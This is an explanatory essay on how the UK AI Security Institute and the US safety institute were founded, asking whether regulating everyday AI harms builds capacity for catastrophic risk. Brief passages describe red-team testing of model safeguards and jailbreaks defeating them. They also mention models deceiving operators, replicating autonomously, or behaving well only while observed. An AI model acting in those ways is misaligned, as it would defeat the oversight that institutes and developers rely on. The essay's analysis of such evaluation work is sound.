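# Where government AI safety institutes came from, and whether regulating everyday AI harms built capacity for catastrophic risk

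## Safety institutes, harm regulators and what an origin could show

A safety institute is a government body whose main work is testing and studying advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union's AI Office does a safety institute's testing alongside the much larger job of enforcing the EU's AI law. All of them study frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm, for example through biological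 weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

Governments already had other bodies that dealt with AI, including harm regulators. These authorities enforce the law against harms already occurring, such as fraud, discrimination, privacy breaches or unsafe products. They include data-protection authorities, equal-employment agencies and consumer-protection offices.

Some influential writers on AI hold that practice in dealing with AI's present, smaller harms will better equip a society for catastrophic ones. Others hold that catastrophic risks differ in kind, so this practice is worth little. How governments built their safety institutes, including whether the institutes grew out of existing harm regulators, is some evidence about who is right.

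### A cyber test and a hiring case

A safety institute's main activity is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model due for release next month would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The institute's staff build a small, isolated practice network, plant known weaknesses in its machines, and give the model the tools a human intruder would use. They tell it to reach a particular file. Then they record how many of the steps it completes, how often it succeeds over repeated attempts, and how much human help it needs. In a second round, they test the company's safeguards by posing as an attacker and trying to persuade the model to help with requests it would otherwise refuse.

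All of this happens before release, so it is called pre-deployment testing. The institute can take its findings to the company and to ministers, but it usually cannot give orders. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers among the traits that the British, American and Japanese institutes share.

Suppose a 58-year-old applies for forty jobs at an employer that ranks candidates with software, and is rejected within minutes each time. She complains to the agency that enforces employment-discrimination law. Its investigators use their legal powers to get the application records, and compare how often the software passed older and younger candidates with similar qualifications. They also look for inputs that stand in for age, such as the year of a degree. If they find a real gap that the employer cannot legally justify, the agency can seek compensation, a penalty or an order to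 stop the practice.

The hiring case starts from an injury, and the software behind it may be nothing like a frontier model. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine prediction to make decisions about individuals. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. An agency could therefore become very good at such cases without examining a frontier model.

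The skills do overlap, though. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before that happens. An official who had worked through that failure would know to ask whether a test result holds outside the test, as anyone evaluating a frontier model must.

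### The claim that practice carries over

The best-known version of the optimistic view is in OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI proposed to release successively stronger systems, and learn from each one, on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition, it wrote, "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening" and to put regulation in place, and lets people work out what they want while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI said the world's institutions would need "additional capabilities and experience" before they were ready for complex decisions about AGI. It wanted to go step by step to minimise situations in which humanity gets only one attempt.

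OpenAI calls this strategy iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gives the latest full statement of the strategy in *Our principles* (2026), where he writes that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He adds that OpenAI does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy, and he expects periods when the company will have to solve serious safety problems together with governments before going further.

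Since then the company has sounded less sure that the institutions are keeping up. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the window was closing for putting safeguards in place before AI capabilities "outpace the institutions responsible for governing them", and he asked for mandatory national rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Gradual release may still be better than the alternative, but after more than three years of it, OpenAI was evidently not confident that governments had learned enough.

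The argument also has a gap when applied to regulators. The 2023 and 2026 statements of iterative deployment concern time and experience in general. Neither contains an argument that an agency with long practice in hiring cases would be better at judging whether a model helps with bioweapons. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) kept such matters apart. It asked Congress to strengthen CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and dealt with teenagers' safety and deepfakes under separate headings, with remedies such as age checks and criminal penalties.

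OpenAI is the company most associated with the claim, but its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had already made the usefulness of ordinary regulation depend on how AI develops. If AI behaves like earlier technologies, conventional policy tools should work. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, the scenario where the claim would matter most, the company expects typical regulation to achieve little and would rather work closely with national executives and their agencies, including safety institutes.

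Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar policy for different reasons. They think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea, and they expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They want governments to pursue resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call many such measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, transparency requirements for developers and duties to report adverse events. Such policies would build "technical and institutional capacities to mitigate AI risks" even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is wrong.

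Bioterrorism is their clearest example. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hampers a terrorist whether the instructions came from a website or a chatbot. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds the history of computer security. Network worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better operating systems and browsers, automated testing, quicker patching and payments to people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

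Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case therefore depends on governments building the defences, but they call the policy response so far "underwhelming" and see no concrete federal action in the United States, even on transparency and auditing, where people on both sides agree. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was more optimistic about readiness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

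Most of the examples involve defences that work against several threats at once. They are a good argument for securing pathogens, but they don't show that people who enforce discrimination law have learned anything about pathogens, which would have to be true for the claim about institutions to hold.

### The claim that catastrophic risks differ in kind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential statement of the opposing view in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. At the extreme are existential risks, where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom wrote that such risks have features that "make ordinary risk management ineffective". He argued that humanity learned to handle danger by trial and error, through repeated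 disasters such as earthquakes, epidemics, car accidents and wars, but that nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that ended the species.

A more recent critic has made this point against OpenAI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, OpenAI wrote that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, published a reply that represents only its individual author's views. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. It also raises an objection about speed. OpenAI expected that within a few years AI would begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the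 1500s. Even if such progress were smooth, a regulator that needs a decade to learn its job could fall far behind.

People who don't expect AI to cause extinction can still doubt that regulating everyday harms prepares an agency for catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI's economic effects have been normal so far. He thinks its dangers are not normal, because AI develops capabilities that even its developers did not foresee. If he is right, an agency that has learned to handle past harms may have prepared for the wrong ones.

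Bostrom's argument against relying on trial and error applies to fewer AI risks than it first seems to. His own list of disasters that people have learned from includes Chernobyl, smallpox and both world wars, and much of what governments call catastrophic AI risk is of that size or smaller. After an engineered outbreak that killed a hundred thousand people, there would still be a next one to prepare for. Trial and error remains possible for such risks, though the errors would be terrible.

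Loss of control is a harder case, and the dispute is about whether a dangerous system would show its faults early. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would, because a system that took commands too literally would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. They regard deception by a model as an engineering problem for developers to catch in testing and in use. The opposing worry is that a capable system behaves well for as long as it is weak and under observation. Years of good experience with it would then be weak evidence of its safety, and could even mislead the institution that gathered that evidence.

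### Five markers of origin

Argument alone is unlikely to settle this, and nobody wants to wait for the catastrophes. The history of the safety institutes offers an indirect check. From 2023 governments that wanted to test frontier models had to find people, methods and powers somewhere. If they built the new bodies from harm regulators, that looks like practice carrying over: the old work had produced something that officials wanted for the new risks. If they started afresh, it looks as though nothing carried over. A body can also come from a third place, such as an industrial-policy unit or a measurement laboratory, and then it inherits abilities that nobody acquired by dealing with harms. (How much weight the inference can bear is a further question, since a government in a hurry might pass over a regulator that had plenty to offer.)

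A body's name and address are poor guides to where it came from. Five markers of origin give a fuller picture.

| Marker | What to look at | Sign of descent from a harm regulator | Sign of a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The task the government set at the founding | An existing duty to stop some harm, now wider | Frontier models or catastrophic risk as a new subject |
| Host organisation | The ministry or agency that houses and pays the body | An enforcement agency | A new unit outside any enforcement agency |
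| First staff | Where the people who did the early work came from | Inspectors, investigators and enforcement lawyers | AI companies and university laboratories |
| Methods | How the body finds things out | Complaints, demands for records, audits of outcomes | Evaluations of models |
| Powers | What the body can make a company do | Existing enforcement law | No powers, or new ones for frontier models |

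The markers can conflict. Suppose a country has a forty-year-old product-safety agency that tests toasters and recalls dangerous toys. Its government opens a Model Testing Unit in the agency's building, and the founding order confines the unit to biological and cyber risks from frontier models. The director hires eleven people from AI companies and universities, and none from the agency's product-safety staff. The new hires spend their time on evaluations. But the agency's old statute also covers the unit, so its officials can demand technical files from any manufacturer.

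The unit's host and powers suggest that it grew out of a harm regulator, while its mandate, staff and methods suggest a fresh start. What the inherited parts do in practice matters more than how many there are. If the unit uses the old power to get access to a model that a company had refused to share, the country has benefited from its earlier regulation of consumer products. If companies hand over their models voluntarily and nobody ever invokes the statute, the agency has contributed little more than office space.

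### Capacity, transfer and two lookalikes

Capacity means the skilled people, methods, information, legal powers, money and working relations with companies that let a body do its job. Transfer means using capacity that an institution built by dealing with ordinary harms to address catastrophic risk. An institute that hires a codebreaker from an intelligence service gains capacity, but this is not transfer, because the codebreaker did not develop those skills by dealing with ordinary harms. If the institute hired an investigator who had learned to spot evasion in technical files while working at a privacy regulator, and the investigator used that skill to review AI companies' safety reports, that would clearly be transfer.

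Capacity transfers between a harm regulator and a safety institute only when someone uses a skill, a file or a power from one on the other's problem. Sharing a building, a minister or a budget line is easily mistaken for transfer. Proximity may make transfer easier, since product inspectors and model testers can at least meet informally.

A government's alarm can also be mistaken for institutional experience. A company releases a startling product, ministers try it, and some months later the government funds a new institute. The release helped to cause the institute, and a defender of gradual release can fairly take some credit for that, since OpenAI wanted policymakers to see what was coming. But a frightened minister knows only that something needs doing. The knowledge of how to do it has to come from somewhere else, and may well come from people who never worked on an ordinary harm. OpenAI's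 claim therefore has two parts, that releases alert governments and that they give institutions useful experience. The first could be true without the second, and an institute founded in alarm and staffed with outsiders would be evidence only for the first.

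## The UK institute: from an industrial taskforce to frontier risk

Britain's institute began as a plan to get AI built and used in Britain. In December 2022 the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised ministers, sent them a memo on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The council recalled in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) that it had told the government to act fast to build national capability. Ministers announced a taskforce to do that in March 2023. By November they had renamed it twice and moved most of its original work elsewhere.

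### Three names in seven months

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about growth. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth. They wanted "sovereign" national capability, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, partly to create openings for British firms. They expected the first pilots within six months. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for computing power.

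Safety was part of the plan, mainly because businesses and the public would be slow to adopt systems they didn't trust. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in making the systems safe and reliable. But the announcement doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and "safe" seems to have meant roughly that the systems would work dependably, without dangerous failures.

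Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines for Britain before anyone knew which would work. The Vaccine Taskforce had a small team, an outside chair, authority to make decisions quickly and a direct line to the prime minister. That design would not suit a regulator, which needs settled procedures and some distance from ministers because companies can challenge its decisions in court.

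On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's outside chair (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The taskforce kept its April goals, but safety research was now to be "a key focus" in the months before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit that autumn. The summit probably did much to bring about this change, since Britain would need something to show the other attendees. AI companies had also promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

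On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It now described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk from the most capable models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The taskforce warned that a model approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and that one better at modelling biology could make biological threats worse. It said a neutral party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Its report no longer mentioned public-service pilots or productivity.

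At the summit in November, the taskforce became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would continue the taskforce's evaluations and safety research. The department kept the other core parts of the mission, which were finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. These had been the taskforce's main purpose in April.

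### The first staff

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed about 1,500 civil servants, and just one of them was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported a team with more than 50 years of such experience between them. (Hogarth offered this as a measure of state capacity, though with an "if".)

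The recruits had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, at Microsoft, and at three organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, whose Cambridge group worked partly on AI alignment, helped plan the research programme. Hogarth does not name any recruit from a regulator of everyday AI harms.

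Three of the advisory board's seven members were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the investor Matt Clifford, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Of the seven, Collins came closest to having worked on regulating ordinary harms; his biography lists online harms and crime reduction among the subjects of his 18-year civil-service career.

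Hogarth wrote that leading on AI safety did not mean starting from scratch, and the taskforce brought in a good deal of outside expertise. ARC Evals, a nonprofit, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The taskforce asked it to assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The taskforce also worked with researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation with a long history in defence, and with the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf led the Trail of Bits work. She specialised in safety-critical software and had run the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop social evaluations.

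The taskforce also drew on the government's experience of COVID. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, and its first director, the civil servant Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. This gives some support to the idea of learning by experience, but the experience came from a catastrophe outside AI, and the taskforce took from it a way of getting things done in Whitehall. It is little evidence of whether investigating biased software prepares anyone for a dangerous model.

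### What the founding paper covered

The department wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It would depend on companies for access to their models, and the department said only that it would "seek" to have the promises made to the taskforce extended to the institute.

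The subject matter was much wider than the taskforce's September report suggests. The department defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological, social and economic harms, whether they affected one person or the whole world. It also included narrow systems, built for one task, if they had high potential for harm. The hiring software in the earlier example might have qualified under that wording.

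The paper listed four priorities for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities with peaceful uses that could also help someone commit cybercrime, make a biological or chemical weapon, or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts**, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, psychological effects and damage to trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security**, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them.
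- **Loss of control**, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously or adapting to human attempts to intervene.

Harm regulators routinely deal with societal impacts, and the department proposed to study them in a similar way. Some evaluations would happen after release and use incident reports and data on how people were using the systems. The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias, or help set up a channel for the public to report harms.

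Yet the department did not look to regulators for the expertise. For work on societal impacts it named the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two research programmes on responsible AI. These bodies do research or give advice, and none enforces the law. Regulators would be among those receiving the institute's findings, so knowledge was to go mainly from the institute to them. The department drew on ordinary regulation in a general way, remarking that several of its ideas for sharing information, such as reporting channels and company disclosures, had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. Borrowing such ideas is a kind of learning from past harms, but it can be done without the regulators who work in those fields.

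The institute's published work soon leaned towards the other three priorities. Its first technical results, released in May 2024 and described in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), covered cyber risks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The institute found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, could defeat the safeguards. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before release. The report contains no results on bias, privacy or discrimination. These tests don't reveal everything the team was working on, but they suggest what the staff thought most urgent or best knew how to measure.

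### A separate route for ordinary harms

Ministers had already left most of AI's everyday harms to existing regulators. On 29 March 2023, a few weeks before they funded the taskforce, they published a white paper on regulating AI. They rejected the idea of a new single regulator, according to the UK government's announcement, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. Instead, existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a harmful decision. Businesses would get £2 million for a "sandbox", a trial scheme to see how the rules might apply to a new product.

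The reasoning was that the harm an AI system does depends on where it is used. Software that is harmless when it drafts an advertisement might be unlawful when it turns down a mortgage, and a regulator that knows lending is well placed to judge the mortgage decision. Ministers later said in *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* that the framework took advantage of the regulators' "deep expertise". But the regulators got no new powers. In the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, warned of "significant gaps" and pointed out that the proposals would at first have no basis in statute.

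This division of work may explain why regulators had so little part in the institute. An authority that oversees lending or workplaces has no obvious responsibility for a model that nobody has yet put to use. Ministers may have left regulators out because frontier models fell outside every regulator's remit, without considering whether the regulators' skills would be useful. If so, the decision to start afresh is weaker evidence than it seems that those skills don't transfer to frontier risk.

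By February 2024 the government accepted that regulating uses of AI might not be enough. Its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* set out for the first time how it might impose binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. But the two routes stayed separate under the next government too. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed what ministers were doing to make AI development responsible. The Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records three separate items: the institute, an industry of private AI testers, and regulation at the point of use.

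### Ten pounds to one

The same announcement in February 2024 gave regulators £10 million to help them build AI skills, understand the risks in their sectors and adapt practical tools. It also cited the £100 million invested in the institute. Ministers admitted that some regulators had the right expertise but others were "less prepared", according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024).

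The House of Commons science committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" that May, as LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reported. Split equally among the 14 regulators the government had asked to publish AI plans, it comes to about £714,000 each, which the committee calculated was 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The committee added that austerity had already left regulators short of money for their existing duties, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It did, however, welcome the institute.

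The ten-to-one ratio can mislead, because the £10 million topped up authorities that already had budgets, lawyers and legal powers, while the institute had to pay for everything from new money. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, which enforces data-protection law, had by then updated its guidance on AI and issued enforcement notices. The institute's £100 million appears to be the sum ministers had announced in April 2023 for infrastructure, procurement and national capability. By November the founding paper was presenting it as proof that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. The department also promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

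The gap in new money was still large, and it complicates the argument about practice. Regulators with £714,000 each could hardly have hired many people who understood frontier models. So if they had little to offer the institute, lack of money explains it as well as any limit on what regulators can learn from ordinary cases. Britain never funded its harm regulators generously, so its experience doesn't show what they could have done about catastrophic risk with more money.

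### Bias leaves the remit

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that its work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

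Critics disputed the claim that nothing had changed. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle told The Independent that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute but was now leaving them unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether it still had any plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. The newspaper also noted that Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

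Ten days later, Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He said the department was dealing with bias through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

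That reply is fairly consistent with the institute's published tests, but not with its founding paper, in which bias, privacy and discrimination made up most of one of the four evaluation priorities. Kyle's predecessors had publicly promised work on these issues, though little of it may have been under way when he ended it.

Neither of the replacements he named regulates harms. A challenge fund, for example, can pay for a better hiring tool but cannot order compensation for someone the old tool rejected. Enforcement stayed with existing regulators, as the white paper had proposed. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, government spokesperson Lloyd (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that the institute's job was scientific research into the most serious emerging risks. She said existing regulators should regulate most AI systems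 at the point of use, under laws on data protection, competition and equality.

The remit also narrowed less than the word "security" suggests. Kyle's letter cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment and control among its research areas, along with how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. The government also brought fraud and child sexual abuse, which are everyday harms, further into the remit in the same announcement that took bias out, with a new criminal misuse team to study them. It seems to have sorted harms more by whether they were matters for the police and intelligence agencies than by whether they were everyday or catastrophic.

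### Size, budget and host in late 2026

By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million per financial year, about ninety times what each regulator would have got from an equal share of the 2024 fund. It was putting more than £15 million into research grants and had priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Companies gave it their leading models before release. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million. This would add £40 million a year to the budget if spread over three years, or £24 million a year if spread over five.

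In mid-2026 the senior staff still came from much the same places as the first recruits. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford. The institute said its policy and operations staff came from Downing Street, the national-security community, start-ups and large companies. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who sent a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

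According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham's government broke up the institute's host department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July 2026. It moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords the institute would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also includes Downing Street.

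In September, Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) that parts of the abolished department had not yet been reassigned. The institute seems to have been settled sooner. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role later that month, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), although the institute's website still named the old department as its parent at the end of November.

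The reshuffle put the institute back beside the work it had shed in 2023. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector also moved to the Cabinet Office, where Burnham set up a new AI Taskforce to pursue growth and better public services, which sounds much like the taskforce of April 2023. Several offices concerned with ordinary harms went elsewhere. Online safety policy went to the culture department, the Office for Equality and Opportunity left the Cabinet Office for the housing ministry, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority left it for the Department for Work and Pensions. These are policy and counter-fraud offices, and the independent regulators were never in the same building. Still, the moves give little reason to hope that proximity will help people working on ordinary harms and people working on frontier risk learn from each other.

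In public, the institute now mostly emphasises how much remains unknown. On 30 November 2026, The Straits Times reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

### The British case by the five markers

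| Marker | Evidence | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | National capability and adoption in April 2023; frontier risk from September; societal harms added on paper in November and partly removed in 2025 | Industrial policy, then a fresh start |
| Host organisation | The science and technology department until 2026, now the Cabinet Office | Central government, outside any enforcement agency |
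| First staff | AI companies, universities and safety nonprofits, with advisers from national security | A fresh start |
| Methods | Evaluations of models, developed with groups such as ARC Evals | A fresh start |
| Powers | None; companies give access voluntarily | A fresh start |

None of the markers suggests that the institute grew out of a regulator of everyday AI harms. The mandate comes closest, because the founding paper includes societal harms, but the institute planned to study those harms and did not take them over from anyone who had enforced the law on them.

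The industrial taskforce contributed more to the institute than the table suggests. It supplied the first £100 million, the outside chair, the direct line to the prime minister and the companies' first promises of access to their models. Money and working relations with companies are part of capacity, and without them the institute would have found it much harder to hire from DeepMind. Britain got both while trying to become competitive in AI, several months before it had a body focused mainly on AI's risks.

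## The US center: a measurement agency given frontier models to test

The United States put its AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce laboratory that Congress founded in 1901, whereas Britain's grew out of a taskforce that was a few months old. NIST works out how to measure things accurately and helps industries agree on standards. It runs atomic clocks and sells reference samples of materials ranging from steel to peanut butter, which other laboratories use to check their instruments. NIST cannot fine a company that ignores its advice, though another agency may make that advice binding.

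NIST does not regulate AI harms, but some of its staff had spent about two decades measuring faults, including racial bias, in AI systems that police and border officers use. The American case is therefore a closer test than the British one of whether work on everyday harms gives people skills they can use on frontier models.

### Faces, then a framework

NIST has compared commercial face recognition software since 2000. Developers send in their software, and NIST's staff run it on the agency's own machines against photographs the developers have never seen. They count false positives, where the software matches photos of two different people, and false negatives, where it misses a match between two photos of the same person. A false positive in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion, and a false negative at a border gate can hold up a traveller whose passport is genuine.

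In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST broke these error rates down by race, sex and age for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing one photo with another, many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Results varied a lot between developers, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. NIST couldn't stop anyone selling a bad algorithm, but it published the results under the developers' names, so a police force could choose a better one.

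In January 2023, on instructions from Congress, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to procedure. An organisation that follows it governs its AI work, maps where a system could do harm, measures those risks and manages them. One of the framework's seven traits of trustworthy AI is fairness, "with harmful bias managed". The framework contains no tests of its own. A bank could use it to organise checks on its lending software, but it was little use for finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

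### An institute the executive order never mentioned

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He gave NIST much of the technical work, including guidelines for testing AI for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order doesn't mention a safety institute, but Elizabeth Kelly, who helped draft it at the White House and became the institute's first director, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the institute was "very much a creature of" the order. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November, as Britain's summit opened.

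The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers testing environments to evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts".

The known impacts included everyday harms. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects. The White House expected regulators to use the institute's technical guidance on such matters when they wrote rules or brought cases. As in Britain, knowledge was meant to go from the institute to the regulators.

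The institute had little money. Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million for 2024–25 and its staff at around a dozen, when Britain had committed about £100 million. At first Kelly gave much of her attention to fake images and text. In March 2024 she described a focus on monitoring such synthetic content, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024).

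In May Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo published the institute's strategy. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the institutions and communities working in the field. She also planned a global network of safety institutes, which would first meet in the San Francisco area, where the US institute had just opened a branch (Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

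By July Kelly was defining the institute's work more clearly. In an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said existing regulators had authority over AI in lending and employment decisions, while the institute would concentrate on the underlying frontier models. She said these models were so new that the institute had to be nimble, and that this was one reason it was not a regulator. British ministers had divided the work in much the same way.

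### One leader out of seven from NIST

By April 2024 the institute had seven leaders, and only Elham Tabassi had come directly from NIST. She had led the work on the risk framework and had earlier developed NIST's measure of fingerprint image quality. As chief technology officer she would run the institute's main technical programmes, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

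Paul Christiano, an outsider who had also advised the British taskforce, would design and conduct the tests of frontier models. He had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Its testing project, ARC Evals, had worked for the British government and was now a separate nonprofit called METR. Both governments were relying on the same small group of people for frontier-model testing, the new part of the job.

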